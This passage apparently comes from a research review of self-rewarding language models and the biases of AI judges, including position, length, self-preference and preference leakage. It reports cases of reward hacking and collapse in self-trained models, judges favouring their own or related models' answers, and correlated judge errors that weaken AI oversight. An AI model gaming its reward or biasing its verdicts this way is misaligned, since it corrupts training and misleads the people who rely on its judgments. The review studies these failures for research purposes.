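Both the judging prompt and the judging examples affected the results. Before the model had seen any judging examples, it ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time with this rubric, but only 26.6% with a prompt that asked it to choose one of five described quality levels. Without the examples, it gave most answers a 4, and the first round produced 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 for the full method.

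| | SFT on answers only | SFT on answers and judging | One self-judged round | Two self-judged rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | not reported | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length (characters) | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
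| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.0% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 34.4% | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

Yuan and colleagues count the fine-tuned model as the first of three iterations, so only two rounds used the model's own judgments. Those two rounds doubled the model's win rate and raised it above those of Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, although DNO's much smaller student later did better with GPT-4 Turbo's help. The answers also more than doubled in length, which may have inflated these raw win rates. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and the self-trained model's lead over the SFT model grew with each round. This supports the finding that the model improved, but people also tend to prefer longer answers.

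Most of the improvement in judging came before any self-training. Training on human-ranked examples raised the model's agreement with people by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added 3.0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model judges better as it gets better at following instructions, because judging is itself a task given by instruction.

Yuan and colleagues describe performance on standard benchmarks as roughly maintained, but scores on three of the four benchmarks in the table fell in both self-judged rounds. GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval also showed no gain in mathematics and logical reasoning. They conclude that their method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. The method seems to depend on the contrast between good and bad answers. Fine-tuning the model on 11,254 answers that it had given full marks, without any rejected answers, produced no improvement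 over the SFT model.

### Why judging may be easier than writing

A model can write four answers and pick the one it scores highest. If the scores carry any information about quality, the chosen answer will be better on average than a first attempt. Training then teaches the model to write answers of that quality on its first attempt. The method uses no outside information, so it depends on the model recognising quality that it doesn't reliably produce.

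The generation-verification gap measures how much a model's answers improve when it keeps only those it approves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and approves 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It keeps 48 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If it approved correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero however good its answers were.

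*Mind the Gap* (2024) found no gap in Llama 2 7B or in two Qwen models with half a billion parameters for nearly every way of checking answers, although these models could answer some questions correctly. With certain ways of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Results on self-rewarding models of different sizes fit this pattern. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the method on three Llama models and measured gains in LC win rate of 0.4 points with 3 billion parameters, 11.2 with 8 billion and 15.6 with 70 billion.

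For factual questions, the gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it generates them also depends on how much exposure the model has had to each fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure. Presumably a model can't recognise a fact it has rarely seen, and gains nothing from checking one it can already recall. This would help explain why earlier work found no gap for Qwen 2 on Natural Questions. The paper also cites cases where models generate better than they judge, and a theory in which self-judged training relies on the gap and gradually closes it.

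### Training the judge as well as the writer

In Yuan and colleagues' method, the self-judged rounds contain no examples of good and bad judgments, so the model's judging can improve only as a side effect. If it doesn't, the model's answers soon stop improving, and the model may begin to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta, therefore adds a third role, in which the model acts as a meta-judge and compares its own judgments.

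The experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose scores varied most. The model then compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and decided which judgment applied the rubric better. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings and trained the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment to the lowest-rated one.

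They also changed how they pair answers, to keep the answers from growing longer. The winner is the shortest answer with a score near the top, and the loser is the longest with a score near the bottom. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and "near" is set to within 40% of that range, the winner is the shortest answer that scored at least 4.2 and the loser is the longest that scored at most 3.8. The table compares LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and both columns use this length control.

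| | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT on judging | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so length is a much less likely explanation for these gains than for those of the first self-rewarding model in 2024. The table is weaker evidence that the meta-judge helped. Meta-rewarding and self-rewarding were almost level after three rounds, and meta-rewarding took the lead in the fourth, although the researchers had trained the judge only in the first two. They also used different length settings in the fourth round, 0.4 for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for self-rewarding. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

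Direct checks of the judge gave mixed results too. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the meta-rewarded model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time after four rounds, and the self-rewarded model 53.0%. Llama 3 agreed 56.0% of the time before any of this training. When each model picked the best and worst of its own answers, both agreed with GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last into the later rounds.

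The meta-judge was also biased toward judgments that gave higher scores, and training made this worse. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time a round later. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided this regress by building pairs of answers whose winner they knew in advance. For each of 20,582 prompts, the open model Mixtral wrote a normal answer. It then altered the prompt slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version, which should be a poor answer to the original. The judge, Llama 3 70B Instruct, compared the two answers up to fifteen times, and the researchers kept one line of reasoning that reached the right verdict. They fine-tuned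 the original judge on the reasoning they kept, then repeated the process with the improved judge.

Over five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same judge trained on human preferences from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 85.6%. However, 8.5 of the 12.9 points came in the first round, when Mixtral supplied the judgments as well as the answers. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% and was highest after the first round. Training a judge on answers to a slightly different question probably helps it detect irrelevance more than it helps it detect subtle errors, since accuracy rose by 25 points on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs but by only 2.5 on reasoning.

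### Judging mathematics one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored complete mathematical solutions and 0.88 when it chose between two next steps. Their method therefore has the model judge its work at each step. It proposes six next steps, compares them in pairs and continues from the one with the most wins. The best and worst of the six form a preference pair for DPO, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt.

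The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers.

| | 7B, whole solutions | 7B, by step | 72B, whole solutions | 72B, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 51.9% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Round 1 | 50.2% | 53.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Round 2 | 51.1% | 54.2% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Round 3 | 53.1% | 55.7% | 55.8% | 60.6% |

Judging each step gave both Qwen2.5-Math models a higher final average than judging whole solutions, which left the 72B model below its starting point. But the averages weight small competitions as heavily as large test sets. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain from judging each step comes from eight more correct answers on AIME and AMC, which together have 70 problems. Its accuracy on the much larger MATH set rose by only one point. The 7B model's 3.8-point gain on MATH is firmer evidence of improvement.

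OpenAI's o1 wrote the examples that taught the models to judge, after a separate reward model trained on step-by-step labels had selected the pairs. Those examples raised the 7B model's judging accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%, and it was 92.2% after three rounds of self-training. The later gains in mathematics therefore relied on a judging skill learned largely from a stronger model.

### Answers that grow alike and labels that are too certain

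A student that improves also writes better losing answers. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank ninefold. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

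Here $\hat r$ is the difference in implied reward between the two answers, and the term in square brackets gives the direction of the update. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracketed term is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If the model represents them almost identically, it learns almost nothing from the pair.

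Their remedy takes the two answers from different versions of the model. The loser usually comes from the model as it was before self-training. To find a better winner, they train a temporary "future" model on these pairs, have it answer the same prompts and use the current model to score the results. With GPT-4o as the benchmark judge, two rounds of this raised the LC win rate from 8.7% to 27.9%. Four rounds of plain self-rewarding took similar computation and reached 19.9%. Using only the old losers reached 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from them. Similarly, SODA always uses the untrained student's answers as losers.

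The shrinking difference slowed improvement under plain self-rewarding, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate was still rising in the fourth round. Self-judging had no special advantage in these experiments. When AutoJ, a model built for judging, did the scoring instead, its 6-billion-parameter version worked about as well as the student's own scoring, and its 13-billion-parameter version worked better.

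As answers grow more alike, the labels also become less reliable, because the judge must choose between nearly equal answers. DPO still treats each label as certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, attribute the decline in small models' performance under self-rewarding to this overconfidence. Their models judged so poorly when prompted that performance fell in the first round, so they scored answers with DPO's implicit reward instead. This reward is higher for answers that have become more probable since the start of training, so each round tends to reinforce the changes made in the previous one.

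CREAM softens the labels according to how stable the model's rankings are. The current model and the previous one both rank five answers to each prompt. Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of rank agreement, is the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently. The consistency rate is $C=(\tau+1)/2$, averaged over all prompts, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l\succ y_w)$$

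If the two versions agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. The training label then gives the winner a probability of 0.8, much like the soft labels in Constitutional AI. At $C=0.5$, the loss pushes the student towards no preference.

The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers.

| | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 80.2% | 80.2% |
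| Round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| Round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| Round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

On GSM8K alone, accuracy with the plain method fell from 78.4% to 59.3%. CREAM largely prevented the collapse, but it did not fix a model's poor judgment. Over two rounds, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% without CREAM and rose to 50.5% with it. An outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' own training labels, raised it to 59.4%.

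The first round is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Its average consistency rate was 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reverse of the model's preferences than to the preferences themselves. Wang, He and colleagues call this level acceptable. The first round has no earlier trained judge, so they compared the usual score with the starting model's raw probabilities, and the two can disagree for reasons unrelated to label reliability. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge that always prefers long answers would be perfectly consistent.

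### How many rounds the gains last

In published experiments, gains have lasted between one and five rounds. The round counts in the table exclude the initial fine-tuning and end when the measure peaked.

| Who measured it | Method and model | Rounds run | Gains lasted | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 2 | 2 | AlpacaEval, raw |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 4 | 4 | AlpacaEval, LC |
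| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4 | AlpacaEval, LC |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Step by step, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B | 3 | 3 | Checked mathematics |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Implied reward, Llama 3 8B | 5 | 1 | Known answers |
| Wang, He and colleagues | CREAM, Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | Known answers |
| Wang, Kulikov and colleagues | Judge training only, Llama 3 70B | 5 | 5 | RewardBench |

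In every case, the people who proposed or modified a method also evaluated it. The chat results look more durable than those on questions with known answers, but an AI judge scored them, and the five-round experiments did not include those chat scores. These studies do not show whether training with a prompted self-judge keeps improving a student beyond four rounds or collapses soon after.

### Rewards from a model's own confidence or votes

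A simpler form of self-judging needs no rubric at all. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability for it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The reward rises the same way whether or not that answer is correct, but accuracy climbs from 60% to 96% if it is correct and falls from 40% to 4% if it is wrong.

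Unsupervised reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the correct answers with the model's own signals. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that many such rewards produce this sharpening, despite their different designs. They helped early in training, when the model's confidence matched correctness, but every method eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings. The researchers still see a use for these rewards in short training on the task at hand, to bring out what a model already knows.

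The outcome also depended on the starting model in other experiments. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards based on a model's own outputs. Majority voting samples sixteen answers and treats the most common one as correct, while self-certainty rewards the model for concentrating its probability on a few possible next tokens. Both failed for Qwen2.5 1.5B on science questions. When the mathematics-specialised version was trained on MATH, majority voting stayed stable, but self-certainty collapsed after about 200 updates.

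Wrong votes seem to be the direct cause of the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with the wrong ones masked. The accuracy of the votes fell steadily before performance dropped, and masking the wrong ones kept training stable. A developer without the true answers can't apply that mask, but the experiment shows that a wrong majority trains the model to give the wrong answer more often, which strengthens the majority.

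Training on more problems can make the collapse worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The paper argues that votes on every problem reinforce a habit that affects all answers, such as a favourite number or format, while only the votes on a particular problem reinforce knowledge about it. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to everything, so its votes always agree. When the researchers changed the model's output so that problems could not share a shift in their answers, the collapse disappeared. It returned when they restored the shared shift.

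These results concern problems with one correct answer, so they may not carry over fully to a judge that uses a rubric. A model prompted to judge evaluates the content of an answer and can reject one to which it assigns high probability. But the same model wrote the answer, and *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that training will reinforce the errors the judge misses. The paper proposes using the model's confidence at each token to find those errors.

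Another fix is to combine voting with a judge. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) does this for reasoning about images and text. The reward starts from how much the model's answers agree, and a judge's score raises or lowers it within fixed limits. The limits prevent a noisy judge from dominating the reward, and the judge's score makes it harder for the model to converge on a shared wrong answer.

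Both repairs still rely on the model's own signals. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) favour training models to be self-consistent, but recommend keeping a term based on true answers or outside rewards so that the model can't satisfy the objective trivially. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports preliminary evidence that rewards may avoid the ceiling if they are based on checks that are much easier than the task.

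## Direct tests of AI judges

A model trained on an AI judge's verdicts also trains on the judge's mistakes, whether it judges its own answers, as a self-rewarding model does, or another model judges them. Researchers can look for these mistakes without any training. They keep the answers fixed and either change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, or compare the verdicts with labels they trust.

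### Position bias

The usual test for position bias is to show the judge two answers, then show them again in reverse order. A reliable judge picks the same answer both times, even though its position has changed. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times in 18% of cases and PaLM 2 XS in 56%.

Newer judges often do better, but not on every kind of text. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026, with reasoning switched off in the models that have it. They ran the swap test on 16 of them. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and on 17% from JudgeBench, whose 350 harder pairs have objectively correct labels. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer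 on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

How often a judge changes its verdict depends heavily on the material. GPT-4o mini did so on 12.7% of the MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of the JudgeBench pairs, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 78.7% on one set of long texts. On answers that contained advertising, the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) were inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average, and the best of them 24.4%. Small judges can be very unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

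Another measure is how far the judge's choice of slot departs from an even split. If $f_1$ is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks the second slot both times, then without ties

$$P(\text{first slot})-\tfrac12=\frac{f_1-f_2}{2}$$

Norman and colleagues found absolute values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. By this formula, Qwen 3 8B must have chosen the same slot in both orders on at least 38% of pairs. A low value is less informative, because a judge that always chose the first slot on 20% of pairs and the second on another 20% would score zero. Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal the problem either, since Qwen 3 8B reproduced its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992.

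Some judges lean heavily towards the answer shown in one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of two summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 samples. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever came first on one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 samples, and its lean was much weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown an unremarkable bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, so developers need to test a judge on the kind of answers it will label.

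The usual correction for position bias is to show the judge both orders and average its probabilities. Suppose a judge prefers the first answer with probability 0.9 when A is first and 0.7 when B is first. A's probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.3, which average to 0.6. The order no longer decides the label, but the label carries little information about which answer is better, and it carries none if the judge outputs only a choice and picks the same position both times.

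*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are most common on pairs of similar quality, which often matter least for ranking models. Errors on these pairs can matter more in training, since self-rewarding draws more of its labels from them in later rounds. Randomizing the order of the responses turns most of these errors into noise, but a fixed order, like that of the gold responses in the DNO re-implementation, does not.

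### Length and style

A judge has length bias if it favours longer answers more than their extra content justifies. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has fallen sharply since 2023, at least with the single rubric they used.

The figures look suspiciously low. In AlpacaEval's data, people preferred the longer answer 62.2% of the time, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.24 between being longer and winning. A judge that agreed perfectly with people would show the same correlation on that data. MT-Bench has different answers, but judges that agree with people on about four-fifths of its pairs should probably show a correlation above 0.01. The measure may therefore have missed part of the effect of length. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.003, yet one Mistral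 student's answers grew to more than five times their original length when GPT-4o supplied the ratings.

Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo for both concise and detailed answers, and length control removed roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two win rates. The regression used for length control adjusts for length whether the extra words are padding or useful detail, and it has no term for headings, lists or tone. Tsai and colleagues note that giving the same meaningless answer to every prompt has scored highly on AlpacaEval 2.0 even with length control.

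### When a judge favours its own answers

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need to know which answer was better to show self-preference bias. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and its own are better on 70. It picks its own answer on 65 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30, or 80 in all. The ten-point gap between its self-preference and its true win rate is the 15 errors it made in its own favor minus the five it made against itself.

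*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a judge favours its own worse answer. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but much of this preference was for answers that were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge answered badly. For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how far the judge's scores for its own answers exceeded the combined scores of several other strong models. Reasoning models also showed the bias by this measure.

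A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, so its votes for its own wrong answer don't prove that authorship matters. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measured how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

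Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But on AlpacaEval, the excess grew with the size of the Qwen2.5 models, from around zero for those with up to 3 billion parameters to 4.9 points with 7 billion, 9.2 with 14 billion and 11.9 with 32 billion. On MMLU's academic questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Most of the models were old by 2026, and on open-ended tasks other AI models decided which answer was better.

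*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models prefer their own answers to others of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The paper measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from comparisons between two other models.

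Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had a bias close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in only 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.23. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the three close to zero, but this does not show that it was impartial, because its baseline of 0.7% implies that it picked the same winner in both orders for only about 1.4% of pairs.

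The baseline counts every pair of outside answers from both sides, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistent judgments but not for a preference for a style that the judge also happens to write in. This distinction may not matter much for training, since a student model would learn the style either way. The measured bias also depends on the two scoring models, which may share preferences of their own. When three experts grouped answers by quality, their groups matched the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

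One way to correct for self-preference is to use a judge that wrote none of the answers. Where that isn't possible, the judge can choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the verdict. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have the judge reason before giving a verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it did, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning.

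Hiding from the judge who made each choice is a simple precaution. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no right answers and found no self-preference when judges didn't know whose choices they were scoring. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

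### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a different model that was trained on its text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers used SFT to train separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, starting from pretrained versions that had not yet learned from another chat model. The judges then compared the students.

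Their leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, when the two students compete with each other. Then

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each student wins 62% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is 24%.

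The often-quoted figure of about 24% is an average over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard for one student model, Mistral 7B, and one pair of judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Across both students and all three pairs of judges, the scores ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%, with a mean of about 15%. The researchers used the Mistral setting to vary how closely the judge was related to the source of the training text.

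| Source of the student's training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 2.8% |

The last row may understate the effect of a shared model family, because its judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A judge with noisier verdicts will show less leakage.

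Training on a judge's labels produced much less leakage than training on its text. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data and then trained it by DPO on each judge's labels for Mistral's own answers, the leakage score was 5.2%. This matters for RLAIF, where many student models learn from labels alone. DNO combines a judge's labels with gold responses from the same model, so its leakage could lie anywhere between the two results, and several rounds of training might increase it.

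With GPT-4o as judge, Tsai and colleagues' Llama student reached an LC win rate of 45.3%, up from a starting score of 31.7%. If a leakage score of 5.2% applied, its win rate under an unrelated judge would be roughly 41%, still well above the starting score. With a leakage score of 23.6%, it would be about 28%, which would erase the apparent gain. Neither leakage score transfers directly, because GPT-4o was also the opponent on that benchmark, and any bias toward its own style would have helped the opponent too.

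Style seems to account for part of the leakage. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic habits and to 9.8% when it removed formatting. The judges were not much better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier was right 82.4% of the time about which of three students had written an answer.

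Warning GPT-4 in the prompt to avoid bias towards student models related to it did not help. On human-labelled pairs that included answers from these students, GPT-4 wrongly favoured them over their opponents more often than the reverse, by 17.8 points without the warning and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced this gap to 7.3 points.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

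Adding a second judge from another developer works best as a safeguard when the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right on 94% of the pairs where they agree. If one is also wrong in 60% of the cases where the other is, that figure falls to 86%, which is only a little better than the 80% from a single judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, and that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Oversight by AI judges may therefore weaken as the judges improve, though better judges also make fewer mistakes.

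The leakage study contains a possible example. Scores for the pair GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero with both students, while each of those judges showed strong leakage when paired with Gemini. The score measures only differences between two judges, so it would miss a preference that GPT-4o and Llama share. If they do share one, replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 as the benchmark judge would only appear to be an independent check.

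### Accuracy where answers can be checked

Norman and colleagues also measured accuracy, and the table shows results for some of their judges. JudgeBench covers mathematics, coding, writing and analysis, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with a known better answer. The MT-Bench figure is agreement with human experts on pairs that the experts did not call ties.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
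|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% |

The best judges now get nearly all the JudgeBench pairs right, even without reasoning. GPT-4o, which supplied the labels in the DNO re-implementation, got only two-thirds right on a test where guessing would get about half. A student model could have learned from its labels what people like in a chat answer, but the labels were a poor guide to which of two solutions to a difficult problem was correct.

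These judges score nearly the same on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on that benchmark but near the bottom on JudgeBench. Agreement with people on ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence that a judge can detect errors, and Norman and colleagues recommend testing judges on at least one benchmark of each kind.

They also recommend reporting Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

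$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time on MT-Bench but had a κ of only 0.51. Chance can't account for all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three possible verdicts and a chance agreement of one third, 84.9% would give a κ of 0.77. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, and κ presumably includes them, so part of the gap probably reflects disagreement over when two answers are equally good.

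### Accuracy where no answer can be checked

Judges do much worse on a task where experts have to rely on their own judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was highly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

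The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, about nine pairs more than guessing would. Every other model scored within the margin of error of chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels 77% of the time, based on scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the label. Before any discussion or filtering by confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the benchmark covers the minority of cases in which experts have a reasonably stable view.

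More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Models still showed position bias. Reversing the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the most affected models tended to be the least accurate, even after averaging their probabilities over both orders.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric had told judges not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

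## Experiments that trace a judge's faults into the trained model

A judge's faults matter for training only if the student model learns them. To find out which faults it learns, researchers either introduce a fault into a judge or measure one the judge already has, then test the trained student on new prompts.

### Single mistakes and doubts about a category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared what two student models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, learned from different judges in 814 training runs. The students answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely to accept the answer than to reject it.

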